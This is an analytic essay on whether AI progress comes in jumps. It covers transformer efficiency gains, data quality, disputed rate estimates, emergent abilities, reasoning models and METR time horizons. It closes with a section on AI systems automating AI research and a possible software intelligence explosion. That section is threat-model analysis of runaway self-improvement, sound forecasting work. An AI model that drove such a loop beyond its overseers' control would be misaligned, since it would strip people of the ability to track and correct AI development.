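Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This estimate can't show whether progress was steady, because they assumed that it was. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho explains that he modelled efficiency as growing exponentially and depending only on the date. If one invention had supplied half the progress in a single month, the fitted curve would still show a constant yearly rate.

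The same team credited the transformer with a 60-fold gain. Even in the best-known estimate of steady progress, then, one invention accounts for about 41% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Ho's model also treated all developers as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

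### Taking a transformer apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. The first experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were ablations, in which they replaced the modern components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones, one at a time, and recorded how much more compute the model then needed.

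Most components made little difference. Models using an older way of representing each word's position in the text needed 44% more compute than those using a newer one. Using an older activation function, the rule that sets how strongly each node responds, required 17% more. Different schedules for slowing down the learning made less than 5% difference. The largest gain came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Models without that change needed 87% more compute.

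Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. If the separate gains multiplied, the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. The team compares measuring gains separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the rest of it, so the test would exaggerate what the modern engine contributed.

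Published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, such as better data, would raise the total to about 76, still about 290 times too small.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The avoidable part fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs as compute increased. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss used in the first comparison, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient.

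The fitted curves show why. If *C* is training compute, the avoidable loss is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM and *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the transformer. To halve it, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much compute, while a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 18. Starting from the measured gain of 7.9, with round figures for compute:

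| Avoidable loss | LSTM needs | Transformer needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9x |
| One half | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 140x |
| One quarter | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 2,600x |

The transformer itself is the same in every row, and its measured efficiency rises only because developers use it with more compute. By contrast, an improvement that always halves the compute needed gives a 2x gain in every row.

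A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. A developer with more compute has to decide how much of it to use for a bigger model and how much for more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The error made almost no difference in the small runs Kaplan's team had studied. According to the formula Gundlach's team derived, the correction yields a gain of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4x at 10²² and nearly 18x at 10²⁴.

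Gundlach and colleagues put the compute frontier of 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a gain of 352x, the better balance of model size and data for 3.7x, and everything else for 2.6x, which multiply to about 3,360x. Measured in logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the better balance, account for 88%. Ho's total is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, many small inventions, or an error in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

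The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI pointed out that the first version of the study projected results from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP out to 10²³. When Gundlach's team made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better, since researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. The conclusion that two changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable than any of the totals, because it held under all these variations.

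That first version, from November 2025, gave a total of more than 20,000x, which people still quote. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that this version extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Much of the difference between the two totals therefore arises because algorithmic gains depend on scale.

### Was the transformer a jump?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Their experiments show that a few changes supplied most of the gain, but not that the gain came suddenly. The transformer's advantage was about 77x at 2017 levels of compute. By 2023, the transformer and a better balance of model size and data were together worth about 1,300x. This 17-fold increase built up over six years, as the compute used for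 notable models grew by about 4.1x a year. At that rate of growth, the efficiency of transformers relative to an LSTM rose by about 63% a year, which looks like a steady stream of inventions on a chart.

The first 77x is a better candidate for a jump. At Ho's rate of one doubling every eight months, it equals about four years of progress, well below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. But that rate includes the gains from the transformer. Apart from the two scale-dependent changes, the innovations that Gundlach's team considered amount to only about 12x over eleven years, with generous allowances for data and tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens). At that rate, 77x equals roughly 19 years of progress. The slower rate is the fairer comparison in principle, since a jump should not count as part of the trend it departs from, but it relies on less certain estimates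 and on innovations that mostly came after 2017.

Both figures assume that the whole 77x arrived at once, which is too strong. Gundlach's team compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Other researchers added attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to LSTM-type networks in 2014, so a weaker version came before the transformer, as Christiano would expect.

People could also easily miss a gain of this size, because quality improves slowly as compute increases. On the fitted curve, giving an LSTM 77 times as much compute cuts its avoidable loss by only about a quarter. Google researchers presented the transformer in June 2017 as a better method of translation. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by about two points on a 100-point scale, which was a clear success to specialists, but few other people had reason to notice it.

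"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, but its large effects took years. Google released BERT, a transformer that helped it interpret search queries, in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs in 2019, GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in 2020, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, the compute used for notable models grew more than a thousandfold. The method was public throughout, and each model was visibly weaker than the next. Observers therefore had five years of warning, although few people in 2017 knew how important the paper would be.

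The study covers only one change of architecture, since the Chinchilla correction changed the training recipe. One case in about a decade is not enough to estimate how often such changes happen.

### Better data

The MIT experiments leave out most of what developers have done to their training data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared the effects of better data and better model recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12x, and six years of better recipes were worth 3.7x.

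All the recipes were transformers, so the low figure for models fits the finding by Gundlach's team that refining the design after 2017 brought little gain, at least at small scale. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about nine billion tokens. By 2025 the builders of such collections were filtering the whole public web, for example by training a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

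Improvements of this kind look much more like Hanson's many small contributions than like one insight, though they can be uneven. The Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with court opinions, patents and scientific papers, did worse than its predecessor in these tests, probably because the benchmarks rewarded ordinary English prose.

Patel and Han warn that both numbers may change at larger scales. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can't absorb much, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think compute savings understate the value of work on models, much of which kept very large training runs from breaking down. That work helps explain how compute could grow a thousandfold, which was necessary for the transformer's growing advantage to be realized in practice.

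### Why the recent estimates disagree

In December 2025 two groups published much higher rates than Ho's earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the yearly fall in compute for a given capability at about 6x, with estimates from 1x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put it at 16x to 60x. The authors of these and the other estimates measured different things:

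| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57x | Data and model recipes, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1x | Small experiments extrapolated to the 2023 frontier |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8x | First stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | Scores on 38 benchmarks, mostly from the first stage of training |
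| MIRI | 16x–60x | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023–2025 |

The Rosetta Stone team combined the benchmark scores of 179 models into one scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute improves capability, they compared models within families that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They attributed the progress that compute did not explain to better methods and data. The estimated gain from these was about 4x a year using the Llama 2 family and about 20x using Llama 3.1, because compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, which left more of the progress unexplained by compute. The team couldn't say why the families differed so much. They also assumed that gains were the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

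MIRI used a different index of capability. For each level on the index, it identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through their compute over time. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line gave a fall of about 60-fold a year. Overall, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

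MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. They can do so by distillation, and researchers usually count only the student model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the compute. Since distillation needs an existing teacher, a 60-fold fall in the compute needed to catch up does not mean the leading developers' methods improved 60-fold. Commenters on the full post added that later models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at benchmarks. Reasoning models also move some compute from training to inference, where this method doesn't count it.

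Estimating a yearly rate of progress from only a few models can produce absurd results. If GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4 within about a month were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. Epoch AI found that published estimates of algorithmic progress, including their error bars, ranged from 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

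He found even this hard to reconcile with how the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10x a year their efficiency should differ a millionfold, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data and scale-dependence explain most of the efficiency gain. Of the two, only better data can explain why capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, since training compute grew little.

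Estimates that agree can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three sources describe different processes, even though all of them put the halving time at six to eight months. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

An industry-wide average can hide a jump at one company. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined the smallest models to score 15% on a benchmark. The compute used to train them fell about 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, and firm-specific methods contributed roughly as much to this drop as progress shared across the field. Some firms are therefore ahead of the common trend at any given time, but the comparison doesn't show whether they gained their lead in one step.

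### An invention that arrives late

A scale-dependent method makes a larger jump if people find it later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that would give a 3x gain today but a 100x gain with future compute. If everyone had kept using LSTMs until 2023, switching to the transformer and a well-balanced training recipe might have given a gain of about 1,300x at once, or nearly seven years of progress at Ho's rate. This adds to the effect of a hardware overhang, because the compute already available makes the method more efficient as well as letting its owner run more of it.

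But Forethought also argues that such a delay is unlikely while compute keeps growing. With 2026 computers, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice. More compute makes a good method easier to recognise, so researchers should tend to make large discoveries before the gains from them become enormous.

Progress would have looked much slower if compute had not grown. Using figures from the study's first version, Forethought calculates that the total gain would have been 155x instead of 21,400x if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 155x figure may understate what researchers could have found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers produced methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for methods suited to small runs.

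Forethought adds that each new scale may allow previously useless methods to work, which makes past progress a weaker guide to future progress. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may be one example. Gundlach's team counted them as a constant gain of 2x, but Forethought cites one study that found 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The advantage was still growing in both studies.

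The most surprising kind of breakthrough would be a method that is worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tests it at 10¹⁸ FLOP will probably drop it, even though it would be about 550 times as efficient as the current design at 10²⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods are possible and that limits on compute could keep people from discovering them.

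The researcher could avoid the mistake by testing the design at several small sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach's team did this for the transformer and found its steeper slope in three days, using eight graphics chips released in 2017. They had the advantage of knowing which design had won.

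## Have recent AI models jumped ahead of trend?

AI models' abilities may jump even if the methods behind them improve steadily. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical chart, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and far above chance after that. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a developer could get a surprising jump just by using more compute with an old method.

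### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains in its review of the dispute, such scores can jump even when the probability that a model assigns to each correct token changes smoothly and predictably.

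As in the earlier example of a 100-step project, a single mistake ruins the result. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰, if its mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The share of correct final answers barely changes until accuracy on each step reaches about 70%, and then it rises steeply. Somebody who measures the steps can calculate the whole right-hand column in advance, much as Fermi's team could predict when their pile would become critical. Schaeffer and his colleagues explained well why some jumps should be predictable, but those jumps still matter to users, because a calculation with one mistake in it may be worthless.

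Scoring also doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using measures that give partial credit. One was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. Models began to improve on both this measure and plain accuracy only once their training loss had fallen below a certain level. Training loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a forecaster who knows the level for a particular ability can estimate when models will reach it. But usually nobody knows the level until some model has passed it.

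Chance also affects whether a model jumps ahead of trend. Developers start training from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models that differ only in those numbers can split into two groups, one that can do a task and one that can't. The groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. An ability appeared sharply when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for that task. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so average performance over many models rises smoothly with size. A company that trains its largest model only once may see a jump that wouldn't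 appear in an average over many runs.

Some researchers can now predict the timing of such changes in small models. They most often study induction, the ability to continue a pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when the components responsible for induction will appear, based on the number and length of the texts used in each training step. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when a simpler component that induction depends on formed. That timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 15% of the training run in advance.

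Howe also tested his method for false alarms. He built an artificial language in which induction couldn't develop but the simpler component was useful for another reason. The warning sign still appeared in all ten runs. He could prevent these false alarms only by adding a second sign, based on how induction works. This is encouraging for abilities that researchers already understand in detail, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to break into computer systems or design a virus.

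### A scale that lasts longer than one test

A single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. On MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at around 93%. On a chart, progress appears to stop because the scores are close to that ceiling.

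The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks to get around this. Epoch AI explains that a model gets a high score if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Researchers can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

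However, the points have no natural meaning. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a jump, measured in years, therefore depends partly on how the scale spaces different levels of ability.

### The first reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for an algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models often give better answers when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to do this well. In this method, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

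In Epoch AI's September 2026 calculation of the index, the best score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6. At the earlier rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about 2.2 years, so o1-mini was roughly two years ahead of trend. (The estimate is 1.7 years using an older edition of the index, which has slightly different scores.) The full version of o1 followed in December and scored 142.7.

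Two years is the most dramatic way to present the result. The best score had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose quickly in the spring of 2024. Somebody who measured the trend over another period would have found a much smaller jump:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Lead of o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2 years |
| Leading non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 10 months |
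| Leading models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 7 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4 months |

The last trend covers less than four months, which is too short to trust, and the first relies heavily on GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The middle two are the most reasonable, and they imply a jump of seven to ten months, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

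Another well-known measure showed no jump. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's figures, as reproduced by Epoch AI, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes with GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that pace, the best model of September 2024 would have had a horizon of about 23 minutes, and o1-preview's was 22. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December, about three months ahead of the same trend.

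The two measures differ partly because they test different things. Many of the index's benchmarks contain math and science questions, where working through the steps helps a great deal. METR's tasks also require a model to use a computer and recover from its mistakes over a long stretch of work, and the first reasoning models were not much better at this than their predecessors.

### A step or a steeper slope?

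Progress sped up after reasoning models arrived. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for leading models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models' results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

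The two trend lines are 4.7 index points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, a jump equal to about nine months of progress on the older line. The newer line also rises almost 8 points a year faster, so after seven months the faster pace had added as much as the jump, and by June 2026 it had added nearly three times as much. In AI Impacts' historical survey, too, sharp changes in the rate of progress usually came with a jump.

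An earlier analysis by Epoch AI does not rule out o1 as the cause of the acceleration, even though it dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval that ended in August. Epoch's method required the old and new trends to meet at a single point, so it could not detect a sudden jump. If the two separate lines are correct, this method would date the acceleration too early. The reasoning-model line, extended backwards, crosses the older one in February 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

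This doesn't rule out a real acceleration before o1. Several leading models improved in quick succession that spring, and Epoch found that continuously steepening curves also fit some of the measures well. Only five models set records between March 2023 and o1, and each has an uncertain score, so nobody can separate these possibilities with much confidence.

### How much of the gain came from the algorithm?

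In the same few months, developers of reasoning models used more reinforcement learning, trained the models to produce long chains of reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore treats the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models as imprecise.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a better comparison because it built its reasoning model, R1, from V3, a non-reasoning model it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, or about a year of progress on the line for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ including V3's training, an increase of about 18%.

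R1 also used far more compute per question than V3 because it wrote out long solutions. But V3 could not have used that compute nearly as well without the new training. The training method fits the definition of an algorithmic breakthrough because it made existing chips more useful at inference. A modest hardware overhang may have made its effect larger. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon rose only from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, and their uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

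Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch found an acceleration on three measures that concentrate on those two subjects, but none on a fourth, WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools, a situation developers have not trained models much for. It has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change in pace. Still, the acceleration may be much smaller for work whose quality is hard to check.

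### Was Mythos a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview was far ahead of trend. The analysis converts the improvement between the two models on a capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so Mythos Preview would have one of about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

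The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation that depends on the relation between index points and task length holding far beyond the lengths anyone had measured. METR reported only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. The gain over Opus 4.6 is easier to defend than the conversion of that gain into working weeks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, pointed out that Mythos was near trend on the Epoch index. Mythos could still have been a large improvement over Anthropic's previous models, because other companies were already ahead of those. For example, Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, scored 162.5 in June 2026, almost 5 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. That is about four months of progress at the recent rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April, so the record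 rose by less than one point, and Epoch's trend line for that day was at 162.0.

Mythos was a larger class of model than Opus, so much of its advantage may have come from size. In that case, it would be a jump for Anthropic but not an algorithmic breakthrough. A new method that worked on all of Anthropic's models should also have improved the smaller ones, but Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored only one point above Opus 4.6.

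However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, found in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded its earlier trend for the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. An index built from nearly 40 benchmarks can stay on trend while one dangerous ability rises well above its own trend. Marcus's point is therefore good evidence against a sudden leap in general capability, but it is much less reassuring about hacking. Two companies exceeded the cyber trend within weeks of each other, which suggests that neither owed its result to a single secret idea.

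### What the unreleased models add

Public models give an incomplete record of progress, because companies finish training models months before releasing them and keep some for their own use. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to the passages of the report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

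With unreleased internal models included, the trend no longer looks like a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. One could argue for that description from the public models alone, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the internal models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider who saw only the step at Mythos would have expected the old pace to resume.

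METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration, with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, which suggests a gradual process more than a single discovery. The estimate has serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

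The first public result from after that period is somewhat above trend. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. The new model is therefore about five months ahead of the line and close to the top of that interval.

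Growth at 1.9 times the old pace since June would have produced a score of about 173. A single six-point jump would have produced nearly the same score, and one model's score isn't enough to tell which happened. Epoch has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates the uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). So a score from November may not be exactly comparable with a trend that Epoch fitted to its September data.

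### From almost nothing to most of a test

The most striking rise of 2026 has been in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same standard setup.

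Nobody can say how many years of earlier progress this apparent leap represents, because the test is new and has no earlier trend. Percentages also exaggerate changes in the middle of a scale compared with changes near the bottom. If the score is treated as a chance of success, the odds of success rose very fast and fairly steadily. They improved from about 1 to 200 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July, a factor of about 86 in four months, or roughly three per month. By early September they were 1.7 to 1, another factor of nearly four in six weeks, or not quite three per month.

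Three scores from two companies are weak evidence for a steady trend, and extrapolating from March would have been risky. Nobody could tell from a score of 0.5% whether models were close to understanding the puzzles or years away from it.

The ARC Prize Foundation also tested Astra on the same day with software OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory, and it scored 99.9%. The model was identical, so the change in software raised the score by more than the best models had gained since July. Forecasters who follow only training runs can miss such improvements. The software may also suit these puzzles and help much less elsewhere.

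### Why time horizons have become hard to read

METR's time horizon should be easier to interpret than an index because it is measured in hours of human work. METR records how often a model completes each task, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that rate is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, that length was 4 hours and 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate, it was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

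The large difference between the two figures means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. On a logistic curve through both points, doubling the task length might lower the success rate only from 60% to 50%, for example. A model that completes 60% of the five-hour tasks instead of 50% therefore gets a horizon twice as long. METR has few tasks of that length, so one or two lucky successes can look like several months of progress. Its uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

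Longer horizons are even harder to measure. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, too few difficult tasks remain to show the length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours, including the figure for Mythos Preview. That figure is consistent with the model being on trend or far above it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

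Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many are extremely unrealistic, partly because METR needs tasks that a computer can score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with records of how OpenAI's staff use AI. Naam finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on the benchmark, and that the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

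Those records still show rapid progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were more successful at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Naam is probably right that the benchmarks overstate how much work people can hand over, but his figures concern high reliability, where progress need not match the rate at lower success rates.

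Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on test questions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he examined. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth accelerates as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's growth does. Similarly, the trend in the best model's performance can steepen when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, even if neither speeds up.

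## Could AI systems that do research make jumps more likely?

METR thinks Anthropic has sped up mainly because its own AI now helps with the research. Yudkowsky and Tallinn expected something like this years before any AI could help with research. The UK AI Security Institute calls this growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* of November 2026.

AI systems that do research could speed up ordinary progress, which would make the trend steeper. They could also help somebody find a rare, very valuable idea, which would cause a jump.

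### When does progress speed itself up?

Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Better AI can offset this by doing more research, but progress accelerates on its own only if each gain in research ability leads to further gains that more than make up for the growing difficulty.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

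| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress fizzles out if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, but no row shows a leap. With *r* at 1.2, the second doubling is only about six weeks shorter than the first, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. A system can start amplifying its own progress before anybody sees that progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without any self-amplification.

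With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI needs at least a month of training, for example, growth can't become infinite. It could still be faster than exponential for a while, which would be fast enough to worry about.

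### Many more researchers on the same computers

Eth and Davidson (2025), at the research group Forethought, make the best-known case for a software explosion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI able to do all AI research could start a runaway loop without more chips. They think the evidence on how much research effort improves algorithms is compatible with *r* being high enough for this.

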